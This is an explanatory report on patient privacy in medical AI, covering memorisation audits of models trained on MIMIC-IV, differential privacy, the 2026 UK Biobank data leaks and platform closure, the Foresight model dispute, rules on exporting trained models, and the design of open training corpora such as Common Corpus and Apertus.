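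The last test covers groups who are easier to identify. The researchers prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurs only once in the training data. Two cases concerned them, one involving sedative dependence and the other a mild manic episode. But these codes are close to the diagnoses the test was looking for, so a model that continues "sedative dependence" with another substance abuse code hasn't revealed much.

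The tests also covered patients over 85, about 5% of the dataset, and none were flagged. This is only weak reassurance, because the model's predictions for these patients were close to chance even with 50 codes. When a model can't predict anything about a group, this kind of test won't reveal private information about its members, although the model may still have memorised a few of their records.

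The six tests found no clear case of the model memorising a patient's data, but they covered only one model, trained on one hospital's records. Someone with the model's parameters could try stronger attacks, and other models may behave differently.

### Comparing with patients the model never saw

A year later, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, made the comparison that was missing from the 48-year-old's case. They trained their own model on the histories of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and held out other patients for comparison.

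Given up to 400 codes from a patient's record, the model reconstructed the next 100 only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for patients it had trained on than for other patients. For patients with depression, the researchers prompted the model with the shortest opening of the record that no other patient in the training data shared. The best version of the model produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so an opening unique to one patient did not make the model reveal that patient's diagnosis. The openings were short and depression often came much later in the record, so a longer prompt might reveal the diagnosis more often.

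To test for memorisation, the researchers trained a second model on the same histories, each with a random label, A or B, added at the end. Medical knowledge cannot predict a random label, so any success in predicting training patients' labels must come from memorisation. The model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for patients outside the training set. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

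The normal model had therefore memorised something, but very little about any one person. It strongly favoured one label for only two of its 228,508 training patients, and it was wrong about one of them.

### What an average hides

Most of these results are averages, and an average can look safe when a few patients are badly exposed. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured membership inference for each patient separately. On each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 diagnostic models on random halves of the patients. Roughly 100 models had then seen any given record and 100 had not. If the models' confidence in the right answer has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ with the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ without it, the attack's success is

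Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an invented example, both standard deviations are 0.6. For an ordinary patient, training raises the mean from 1.0 to 1.1, and the attack scores 0.55, barely better than guessing. For a patient with an unusual illness, it rises from 1.0 to 3.0, and the attack scores 0.99. If one patient in a thousand is like the second, the average is still 0.55.

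The real datasets showed this pattern, with near-perfect scores for a few patients. In the emergency department records that accompany MIMIC-IV, the share of patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, was more than twice as high among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Black patients and people with cancer were also overrepresented. Small groups tended to be at higher risk, probably because a model has few similar records to learn from and relies more on each one.

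*Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) found that membership attacks on artificial hospital records did no better than chance once the generator had trained on more than 500 samples. This result is reassuring for the typical patient, but a few people could still be exposed.

The risk depends on what an attacker already knows. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on the six tests, told MIT News that there is little risk if the attacker needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests, and Huang and colleagues made a similar argument about email addresses. Ghassemi's point holds for most patients, but Knolle and colleagues found that some stayed highly exposed when the attacker had only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, which a relative or colleague might know. Learning that someone is in MIMIC-IV reveals only that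 they went to a particular Boston hospital.

### Harm without an attacker

Memorisation can also affect a patient's own care. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions about returning patients from models trained with and without their earlier records. In the emergency department data, including the earlier records significantly changed 2.25% of later predictions from a random forest, a standard method for tables, and 0.12% of those from a neural network.

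The changes shifted predictions towards the patient's earlier state of health. When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on records from when they were healthier were more likely to miss it. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and the deployment was simulated. But de-identification makes the problem harder to fix, because a hospital can't easily tell which of its returning patients are in the training data.

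### Models trained on doctors' notes

Doctors' notes are full of names and anecdotes that coded histories leave out. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, without de-identifying them, to see the worst case. The accuracy of the model's first-choice diagnosis rose from 48.6% to 54.8%. The model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information, including 901 names. Most of the rest were dates and ages, and a model can sometimes guess an age without having memorized it.

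De-identification would have removed most of these, but not everything a patient might want to keep private. In 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original notes, reviewers found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance use and unusual treatments.

A developer who stops training early, when the model is most accurate, would still get a model that has memorised a good deal of text. In a second model, which already had medical training, memorisation rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

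### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy, which the British guidelines recommend for government data, limits memorisation with a mathematical guarantee. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and any set S of models that training might produce. The guarantee is

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

With a small ε and a tiny δ, any single record makes little difference to the outcome. To achieve this, the training program caps how far each record can change the parameters at each step, then adds random noise. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows, since e^ε is about 7 when ε is 2 and about 400 when ε is 6.

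*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) measured how much performance private training loses on MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. Its models assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, choosing from the 50 most common codes. The table shows the best private method at each privacy level.

| Privacy | F1 score for diagnosis codes | Membership attack (0.5 is chance) |
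|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| ε = 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| ε = 4 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| ε = 2 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Even the loosest setting reduced the F1 score by more than a third, a loss few hospitals would accept. It also reduced the average attack's success from slightly better than chance to chance. Scores tended to be lower for rarer codes. This is hard to avoid, because a method that limits the influence of any one record also limits what a model can learn from the only patient with a disease. Patients with rare conditions, who often need the protection most, may also lose the most accuracy.

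Privacy protection may come to reduce accuracy less. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues cite recent work in which models with strong privacy guarantees lost very little accuracy. Dufour and Duncan's models had only 1 billion parameters and read only the first 512 tokens of each summary.

The strength of the privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Most developers apply it to each scan or hospital stay, but a patient with three stays has three records, so at ε = 2 per record, the guarantee for the person is only about ε = 6. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, protecting each heart tracing separately still left many later predictions changed, even at ε = 1, while protecting each patient as a whole left at most two changed at any setting. Knolle and colleagues protected whole patients by discarding all but one tracing for each, which itself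 made the models less accurate, so they could not measure how much the privacy protection alone reduced accuracy.

Most models built from MIMIC have no such guarantee. Johnson and colleagues ask researchers to treat any derived model as containing sensitive information and to share it on PhysioNet, the platform that distributes the dataset, under the same agreement as the records. This rule is sensible while the evidence is this mixed. Anyone who downloads a model there could get the records on the same terms, so they would learn little from a memorised history that they couldn't already look up.

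## UK Biobank and NHS Foresight, records shared under controls

Researchers who use MIMIC-IV can keep patient records on their own computers, and UK Biobank allowed much the same for 12 years. UK Biobank is a charity, funded partly by public bodies, that holds health records, questionnaires, scans and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. In 2024 it moved most researchers to a cloud platform and stopped letting them download participants' records, but in April 2026 some of those records were offered for sale online. The data for Foresight, an AI model trained on the records of most people in England, stayed inside a secure data environment, but the project ran into trouble over whether the model's makers had permission to train it at all.

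### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank (2026) sets out the history of its access rules in a report by its Oversight Committee, which investigated the sale.

| Period | What approved researchers could take away |
|---|---|
| 2012 to 2020 | De-identified records, by download |
| 2020 to mid-2024 | The same, except whole genome sequences, which stayed on the new platform |
| August 2024 to April 2026 | Results of analyses, which nobody checked; records only with an exemption |
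| From 23 April 2026 | Nothing, because the platform was closed |

UK Biobank vetted institutions and researchers and had each institution sign a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement. Researchers had to keep the data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it at the end of a three-year project. Each institution also had to declare that it was complying. The committee's report calls these declarations "a real-time mechanism" for oversight, although institutions made them only once a year.

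UK Biobank built the platform in 2020 mainly because of the size of its data, more than privacy. Genome sequences for 500,000 people take up petabytes, far too much to download, so researchers had to analyse them on the platform. Four companies that were helping to pay for the sequencing used it first, and other researchers got access in September 2021. Researchers could still download all the other data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank adopted a policy it called "Platform-by-default".

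By then, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received downloads. About 3,000 projects were still running and could keep their copies until they ended. In its June 2026 report, the committee counted roughly 700 institutions that had not confirmed deletion after their contracts expired, and another 200 with exemptions from the new policy. The contract already allowed UK Biobank to audit deletion, but an audit can only find copies that an institution knows about or admits to having. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that oversight should continue after a researcher gets access, in proportion to the risk, instead of ending once an application is reviewed.

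### Patient records on GitHub

Many journals require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and researchers often post it on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Some posted participants' records with the code. This is easy to do by accident, for example by uploading a whole project folder, or a notebook file that stores code with its output, such as the first rows of a table.

Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, says staff first found such data online in 2022, and found more as journals increasingly asked for code. On 14 March 2026, The Guardian reported that such data had appeared online dozens of times. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates for over 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's summary of the newspaper's findings, *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). UK Biobank had sent at least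 80 legal takedown notices, according to Rocher and Morley's editorial in the medical journal BMJ, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*.

The Guardian also tested whether de-identification had worked. A reporter found a volunteer's hospital diagnoses in the data, with her consent, using only her month and year of birth and the details of one major operation.

Collins replied that UK Biobank had "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified", and that the volunteer had made the match possible by giving the newspaper her details. Her agreement made the search acceptable, but a relative, colleague or former partner who knew the same two facts could have done it without asking her. UK Biobank can't see what people do with copies on their own computers, so it would probably not hear about a successful search. The Oversight Committee puts known re-identifications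 at fewer than one in 500,000 over 14 years, but that figure also leaves out any that UK Biobank never heard about.

A participant's month and year of birth and the year of a particular operation can be enough to find their row in a file, as a rough calculation shows. Participants were aged 40 to 69 when they joined, so their birth dates are spread over roughly 400 months. In a file of 400,000 people, about 1,000 share any given month and year of birth. If one person in 500 has had the operation, about two of those 1,000 would have had it, and knowing the year of the operation would usually leave one. Anyone who finds that row can read all the other diagnoses in it.

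medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), by a British campaign group for medical privacy, argues that de-identification only prevents people from finding someone they don't know. The group goes too far in saying that knowing "anything" about a person is enough, since a birth month alone leaves about 1,000 candidates. UK Biobank also withholds exact birth dates, hospital names, rare occupations and doctors' free text, and it blurs faces in brain scans. Genetic data is unique to a person, but using it to identify someone requires a matching sequence with a name attached. These measures rule out many searches, though evidently not the reporter's. The committee's own report is inconsistent on this. Its covering letter says that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information", while a later section accepts that a motivated person could identify someone by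 combining the records with public information, though not easily.

After the exposures, UK Biobank introduced compulsory security training and daily automated searches of code repositories. Since 30 April 2026, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has also required researchers to register their public accounts and to run a checking program on their code before posting it on GitHub. These measures do not retrieve files that strangers had already copied.

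AI developers could collect UK Biobank records that researchers have posted with their code, because training corpora routinely include public code. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* forbids researchers from letting participants' records get into a public generative model, including by posting them on GitHub. No one is known to have documented leaked UK Biobank records in the training corpus of a general-purpose model. Many developers discard large data files when they collect code, which would have removed the biggest exposure, but a few rows printed in a notebook could remain. UK Biobank could search an openly published code corpus for leaked records, because it knows which participant identifiers it gave to each project.

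### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. UK Biobank already paid a contractor to monitor the internet for its data, but the contractor had missed the listings. Staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

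| What the listing showed | Where the data came from | How it left the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Coded health records, said to cover all 500,000 participants | A project at Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's login |
| A screenshot of a table, with code for extracting protein measurements | A project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | Unexplained |
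| Too little detail to tell; an extract included some health outcomes | A project at Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account |

The explanations come from the hospitals, and UK Biobank acknowledges that it had little opportunity to verify them. It could tell where the data came from because each project's records have their own participant identifiers. Much like canary tokens, these can show which project received the data, even from a screenshot. The method has limits. In the second case, Chao-Yang Hospital reviewed a dataset from the seller and said it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank matched that dataset to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, but the identifiers in the original screenshot belonged to Chao-Yang's project. A further tip, about a Chinese training company, came with a sample that staff could not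 conclusively link to any project.

UK Biobank believes nobody bought records through the three listings. That may be right, but the monitoring contractor obtained participants' records connected with the third listing, so someone was able to deliver them. Xianyu does not transfer files itself, and some sellers mentioned an online storage service. Alibaba quickly removed the listings and began blocking new ones.

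The records got out because the platform classified files as data or results according to where they came from. It blocked downloads of every file that UK Biobank supplied. Files that researchers created on the platform counted as results, which they could download because they needed them for publications. Someone could therefore open a protected table, change it, save it as a new file and download it, and the sellers seem to have done this. UK Biobank's rules and training prohibited it, but the platform's operator checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

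The missing control was output checking, in which staff or software inspect everything a researcher wants to take out. It is one of the Five Safes, a British framework for research on sensitive data that covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. UK Biobank said it followed the framework, but under "safe outputs" it listed its review of researchers' publications, which can happen only after results have left the platform. In March 2026, a month before the sale came to light, medConfidential had complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform ran "seemingly without output checking".

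UK Biobank had known that checks were missing and was preparing to add them. It estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it decided to wait for an automated system. In 2025 it had also agreed to keep general practitioners' records off the platform until checks were in place. That condition was sensible, but the hospital diagnoses of 500,000 people were already on the platform without checks. Manual checks with a strict limit on downloads would have slowed research considerably, but much less than closing the platform did.

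UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, at the government's request, and stopped all the analyses running on it. It banned the hospitals named in the three listings. The committee's report followed in June with nine recommendations, all of which the board accepted:

1. Tell a board committee about an incident within 24 hours.
2. Be able to contact all participants on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of security.
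4. Review the rules on access, and the penalties for breaking them.
5. Set up a security team that looks for exposed data.
6. Get downloaded copies deleted, and audit the results.
7. Prevent participants' records from leaving the platform.
8. Commission research on re-identification, including by new AI models.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

Participants were most upset about learning of the sale from the news, and the second recommendation reflects this. UK Biobank took two weeks after the minister's statement to finish sending emails and letters to about 425,000 people. By 22 May, 158 people, fewer than one in 2,500, had confirmed they were withdrawing.

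### Reopening in stages

UK Biobank first told researchers that it expected to reopen the platform in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later announced a phased return from September. At first, researchers would not be able to download any results. Later in 2026, staff would begin checking a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. In the committee's detailed schedule, the software that makes the decisions is due slightly later, between April and June 2027.

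UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for restoring access. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied, and each institution had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletion of old data. The third condition gives UK Biobank power over institutions that ignored its earlier reminders and still want access, but it has no effect on a group that has finished its research and kept its copy of the data.

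The platform was still closed in mid-September. On 22 October, Collins said an independent security company had found that the platform met the requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and health data bodies, as Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening", including what they will be able to take off the platform.

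### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as EHRMamba2 does. Researchers led by University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, inside NHS England's secure data environment. They announced the project in May 2025, and NHS England paused it in June.

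The pause followed a dispute about permission. General practices had supplied some of the records during the pandemic for research on Covid-19. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted them about using the records to train an AI model. The researchers replied that they had approval, that the project was confined to Covid-19, and that the records and the model stayed under the health service's control. They also argued that a model trained on a whole population could learn about rare diseases and minority groups that smaller datasets cover badly.

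The researchers' case is strongest on security, since no one has reported any record leaving the environment. It is weaker on whether the records were used for the purpose they were supplied for. A model that predicts Covid-19 complications from a full medical history also learns to predict heart attacks and depression, and limiting what researchers may study with it does not remove those abilities. A doctor who agreed to supply records for use in a pandemic could reasonably regard training such a model as a different use.

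medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) attacks the project on several grounds, prompted by a preprint about it from August 2026. The group writes that the preprint contains no results from the secure environment, because the researchers had not asked for any to be checked before the pause. It therefore wants to know what the praise in the 2025 press release, including quotations from two cabinet ministers, was based on. It offers three answers: the researchers have checked results that they haven't shown, the claims had no basis, or results left without a check.

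A fourth possibility is that the press release mainly described what the model might do, which would require no results. The lack of exported results doesn't show that the model performs badly, since the researchers may have tested it inside the environment. But it means that, more than a year after the announcement, outsiders have no evidence that Foresight works, and the people who promoted it are responsible for providing some.

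Another dispute concerns the word "de-identified". Data protection law applies only to personal data, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, does not treat data as exempt merely because names have been removed. Under its guidance, as Rocher and Morley summarise it, data is personal if someone could re-identify people in it using public resources and standard investigative techniques. medConfidential writes that the ICO, NHS England's officials and the preprint's authors all accept that Foresight's records are personal data. It also refers to an investigation report that seems not to be public. This is a critic's account of the regulator's view, but it is consistent with the guidance. The Guardian's experiment shows how such re-identification can work.

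medConfidential wants the model to stay where it is for good. Researchers would test it inside the environment and publish only the knowledge they gained from it. The group's example is the finding of a British trial that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped some patients with Covid-19, a result that other doctors could read, compare and challenge. However, that finding came from a trial that assigned patients to treatments at random. A model trained on past records can't normally establish that a drug works, because doctors choose drugs partly by how ill a patient is. Foresight's intended product is a prediction for an individual, so a hospital could benefit from it only by running the model. It might do this by sending a patient's history into the environment and getting a prediction back. The parameters would stay inside, although someone with access could still test the model through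 its answers, as Tonekaboni and colleagues did with EHRMamba2.

### Why a model is harder to check than a table

If the researchers had asked to export Foresight, a checker would have had to decide whether its parameters contained anything about a particular patient. For a table, a checker can mostly follow rules. UK Biobank, for example, tells researchers to round or suppress very small counts, and requires websites that let the public browse its statistics to base each figure on at least 100 participants. A checker can read a table of diagnoses by age group, see that one cell contains two people, and send the table back. The main difficulty is comparing a table with earlier ones. If one table covers 340 patients and another covers the same patients except one, subtracting the second from the first reveals that person's details.

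A checker can't read a model in this way. In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks to export a model with 100 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the file is 400 megabytes. The model was trained on 20 medical codes for each of 500,000 people, which take up 20 megabytes at two bytes per code. The file is therefore large enough to hold the whole dataset 20 times. The model may not have memorised any of the data, but a checker can't rule that out from the file's size or appearance.

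The checker can still run several useful tests. Some kinds of model store training records. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes predictions about a new patient by looking up the most similar earlier patients, so exporting the model also exports their records. A decision tree, which sorts patients with a series of questions, may have a final branch that contains only one person. A program can detect both problems by inspecting the model's structure.

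The checker has to test a neural network by attacking it, trying to extract records or work out who was in the training data. Staff in a secure environment are well placed to do this because they have the training records and can hold back other patients' records for comparison, as Stibbe and colleagues did. But training a model the size of Foresight 200 times, as Knolle and colleagues did with their diagnostic models, would take too much computing, and tests that need less give only an average. Passing shows only that these attacks failed, and someone may develop a better one after the model has left the secure environment.

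SACRO-ML, a free program British researchers wrote for secure data environments, automates some of these tests. It checks a model's structure, runs membership inference and related attacks, and produces a report for the staff who decide whether to release the model. It works best on fairly small models trained on tabular data. The checker can also examine how the researcher trained the model. If the training program correctly applied differential privacy at the level of whole patients, the privacy guarantee also holds against future attacks, but the method makes the model less accurate.

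All of this assumes an honest researcher. The people who exported UK Biobank records apparently disguised them as results, and records are much easier to hide in a model than in a table. In the example above, the researcher could overwrite the last eight of the 32 bits in each parameter with patient records. This would change each parameter by at most about 0.003%, so the model's predictions would barely change and attacks that use them would not find the hidden records. These bits could hold 100 megabytes, five times the size of the dataset. Rounding every parameter before export would destroy records hidden this way, but a determined researcher could also train the model to memorise them. No one is known to have done either at UK Biobank.

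### Rules for taking models out

UK Biobank lets researchers make the first decision about whether a model can be shared. Its AI rules allow approved researchers to share a trained model unless it could retrieve participants' records, generate "equivalent (actual or synthetic)" records, or otherwise replace access to the data. Read literally, this bars sharing any model that writes realistic patient histories, even if it has memorised no participant's records. The rules do not specify a test, and the person applying them usually wants to publish the model. Researchers must also return the model's parameters to UK Biobank, which can pass them to other approved researchers. This is less risky than it sounds, because those researchers could apply for the underlying records anyway.

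The Oversight Committee thinks there is "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. The tests on models trained on MIMIC-IV found much less leakage than this suggests, but they covered only a few models. The committee asked for a faster review of the question. Its description of the planned checking system covers files that contain participants' records but includes no test for trained models.

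UK LLC, a secure environment that combines data from long-running British health studies, has a much simpler rule. It does not let researchers bring AI models in or take them out, though it keeps the policy under review (UK LLC, 2026). UK LLC bans exports of every type of model because participants' details could be embedded in the parameters. Researchers can share their code with others in the environment, who can then retrain the model.

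In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controls access to many large genetic datasets, restricted the use of generative models trained on its controlled human genomic data. Approved researchers may train these models but may not share them outside the approved project or keep them after it ends, so the NIH treats the models much like the data itself. Its restriction is narrower than UK LLC's because it covers only generative models, and firmer than UK Biobank's because researchers don't have to judge whether a particular model leaks data.

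Strict rules are easier to enforce while tests of large models remain so unreliable, but they also limit the medical use of models. UK LLC acknowledges that researchers have good reasons to export models, such as testing them on other patients or using them in clinics. A model may fail on a population it wasn't trained on, and a hospital won't know this in advance unless it can test the model on its own patients. One way to reduce this risk is to bring the new patients' data to the model inside a secure environment and release only the accuracy figures, which a checker can review like any other table.

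## Common Corpus and Apertus, corpora that outsiders can inspect

Only approved researchers could look through the records used to train Foresight, and most commercial developers keep their training corpora secret. A few developers publish theirs. Pleias, the French company that wants to build small models for public administrations, released Common Corpus, which comes largely from governments and libraries. Harvard has released the text of nearly a million library books. In September 2025, a group of Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a pair of language models, together with the programs that assembled their training data. Outsiders can search such corpora for errors and private details, but they probably couldn't find well-hidden poison.

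### What Common Corpus contains

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 2 trillion tokens in 517 million documents, all out of copyright or under an open licence.

| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 886 | Old books and newspapers, many from national libraries |
| Open Government | 407 | Patent records, laws, court cases, company filings, trade documents |
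| Open Code | 283 | Programs from GitHub |
| Open Science | 281 | Research papers and theses |
| Open Web | 73 | Wikipedia, StackExchange, transcripts of YouTube videos |
| Open Semantic | 68 | Facts from Wikidata, turned into sentences |

Culture and government make up nearly two-thirds of the total. A few institutions supply much of both. The US patent office accounts for almost half of the government tokens, and newspapers that the Library of Congress digitised account for more than a fifth of the culture tokens.

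Little of this text is in ordinary web crawls. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of the pages from the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb overlapped with Common Corpus. Much public material is in PDFs and bulk downloads, while crawlers mostly collect web pages. A government that wants developers to use its archive may therefore do better to give them the files than to wait for a crawler.

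Each document has 11 fields, including an identifier, a licence, a date, a title, a language and the institution that published or collected it. The identifier often links to the original. Users can leave out a source they distrust, or filter by date if they want a model with no knowledge of the world after 1900. No field gives a hash, a version number or whether software has altered the text.

Published figures also let outsiders check the documentation. The paper describes its collection of European Union law as 57,000 documents in 24 languages, but reports 65 billion tokens for it. That is about 48,000 tokens per document in each language, the length of a short book. Most EU acts are much shorter, so the description probably fits an earlier, smaller version of the collection.

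### Scanning errors, private details and offensive text

Old newspapers scan badly, and the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came partly from a bad scan. Pleias wrote several programs to deal with scanning errors. One of them, OCRoscope, applies a language detector to every sequence of seven words. The detector recognises a long French article as French despite many errors, but it fails on short garbled sequences, so the share of failures indicates how bad the scan is.

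For an issue of *Mercure Français* from 1793, the detector failed on 41% of the runs. The French National Library had estimated that 85% of the words in the same document were correct. Both figures can be true, although Langlais and colleagues present the library's as much more flattering. If 85% of words are correct and errors are spread evenly, only 0.85⁷, or 32%, of seven-word runs contain no error.

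Another program, the language model OCRonos, corrects the text. It turns "r e dundancy" into "redundancy" and rarely changes a correct word. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it can rewrite badly damaged pages instead of correcting them. An invented sentence could then enter the corpus under a library's name and a date such as 1793, and a reader would have to check the scan to find out. Pleias also built OCRonos from Meta's Llama 3, so even this very open corpus contains some text from a model whose original training data nobody outside Meta can audit.

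To protect personal data, Pleias searched for phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers, IP addresses and web links, and replaced those it found with realistic invented ones. It worried that blanks or labels would make models worse at handling real text. The standard software found only 55% to 60% of the texts with phone numbers, and extra search patterns raised this to 85%. About 15% of these texts would therefore keep a real number, and a reader couldn't tell which ones. An invented number could also belong to someone. Names are not on the list of things Pleias replaced, so a text about mould in a tenant's home would still include her name.

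Pleias handled offensive historical text with Celadon, a small classifier that scores passages for violence and for racial, sexual, religious and disability bias. A larger language model labelled most of its training examples. Celadon checks 100,000 passages in five minutes, compared with 3.4 hours for the larger model, which makes it practical for a corpus of this size. Filtering is reasonable for training a chatbot that should not repeat insults from historical newspapers, but it makes the corpus a less reliable record of what those newspapers printed.

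### Harvard's more cautious editing

Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes how Harvard retrieved its copies of the scans from Google and released 983,004 volumes that it believes are in the public domain. Harvard's team made different choices from Pleias on most points.

| | Common Corpus | Institutional Books |
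|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 trillion tokens | 242 billion tokens |
| Access at launch | Anyone | Anyone for the catalogue data; for the text, people who accept noncommercial terms and give contact details |
| Documentation | Source, licence, date and institution, where known | Library records, with machine-made labels marked as such |
| Scanning errors | Software corrects the text | The original text, with a cleaned version beside it where suitable |
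| Offensive text | A classifier filters it | Harvard keeps it and warns users |

Harvard's request for contact details is a small obstacle for an auditor, but it gives Harvard a list of people to tell about a mistake. The council with the housing complaints has no such list. Personal data is also less of a concern in these books, because at least 60% of the collection dates from between 1820 and 1920.

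Nearly a third of the collection has no usable publication date. This matters for models that are supposed to know nothing after a certain year, because a single misdated book could teach them about a later war. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) names two such models that researchers have already trained on the books: TypewriterLM, which learned from English text from before 1913, and talkie-1930.

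Lowry-Duda and colleagues also released a new version of the books that mostly labels text instead of deleting it. Their software marks indexes, title pages, languages and repeated paragraphs, and scores how hard each paragraph is for a small language model to predict. The user then decides what to drop. The software doesn't correct individual scanning errors, because the team puts fidelity to the source first. It deletes page numbers and running headers, which makes it harder to cite a passage's original page, but the earlier release still has them. Labeling text and leaving scanning errors in place makes it easier to trace a model's mistake to a printed book than silent correction would. It also leaves more work to developers, who may well drop everything that isn't clean English.

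### Apertus and its filters

Apertus comes from two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and each was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The project released the models, earlier versions saved during training, the training code, and scripts that rebuild the training data from public datasets (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

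Most of the text comes from web crawls. The team also collected 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss material, mainly court decisions, parliamentary records and websites, but left it out of the initial training to keep the models neutral.

The Apertus team removed older pages from its training data if the websites they came from later refused AI crawlers. Developers who obey robots.txt, the file websites use to refuse crawlers, usually check only the version in force when the crawler visited. The Apertus team took the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text and fetched each site's robots.txt as of January 2025. If a site had blocked any of a dozen or so AI crawlers, the team removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

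Common Crawl has argued that the people who train models should apply opt-outs, and Apertus is evidence that this is practical. But the Apertus team assumed consent when it could not reach a site's robots.txt file, and a site's opt-out doesn't cover copies of its pages elsewhere. The people described on a page also have no say, so a tenant's objection has no effect if the council's website allows crawlers.

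Apertus's privacy filter is narrower than Pleias's. It replaces email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but not phone numbers. It skips code and mathematics, where it produced too many false positives. The exception for code means it could miss personal records like those of UK Biobank participants, which researchers posted alongside programs.

To filter out offensive text, the team removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages, except in some collections it considered clean enough already. A fixed percentage is easy to apply but arbitrary, because it removes the same share whether a language's web pages are mostly polite or full of abuse.

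### The Goldfish loss

Filters can't catch every private detail or copyrighted passage, so the team also changed how the models learn. In ordinary training, the program adjusts the model to make every token of a passage more probable. The Goldfish loss skips about one token in 50. The model still reads the skipped tokens, but the program never rewards it for predicting them. In the notation of the Apertus report, the loss for a passage of L tokens is

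loss = −(1/|G|) × Σᵢ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. In an invented example, the passage is "Black mould covered the bedroom ceiling", each word is one token, and the program skips "bedroom".

| Token | Probability the model gives it | −log P | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mould | 0.50 | 0.69 | Yes |
| covered | 0.10 | 2.30 | Yes |
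| the | 0.60 | 0.51 | Yes |
| bedroom | 0.05 | 3.00 | No |
| ceiling | 0.40 | 0.92 | Yes |

Ordinary training would average all five values, giving 1.48, and "bedroom" would account for much of the adjustment to the model. The Goldfish loss leaves out "bedroom" and averages the other four, giving 1.11. The model can still learn that "ceiling" follows "bedroom", but this passage never trains it to write "bedroom" after "covered the". When it later continues the passage, it has to guess that word, and a likelier one such as "kitchen" leads to a different sentence.

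The program has to skip the same token every time the passage appears. If it chose new tokens each time, the model would learn "bedroom" on the next repetition. The Apertus team's program therefore calculates a hash of the preceding 50 tokens and uses it to decide whether to skip the next one, so identical passages always have the same gaps. The report calls the choice random in one place, but the published algorithm uses the hash.

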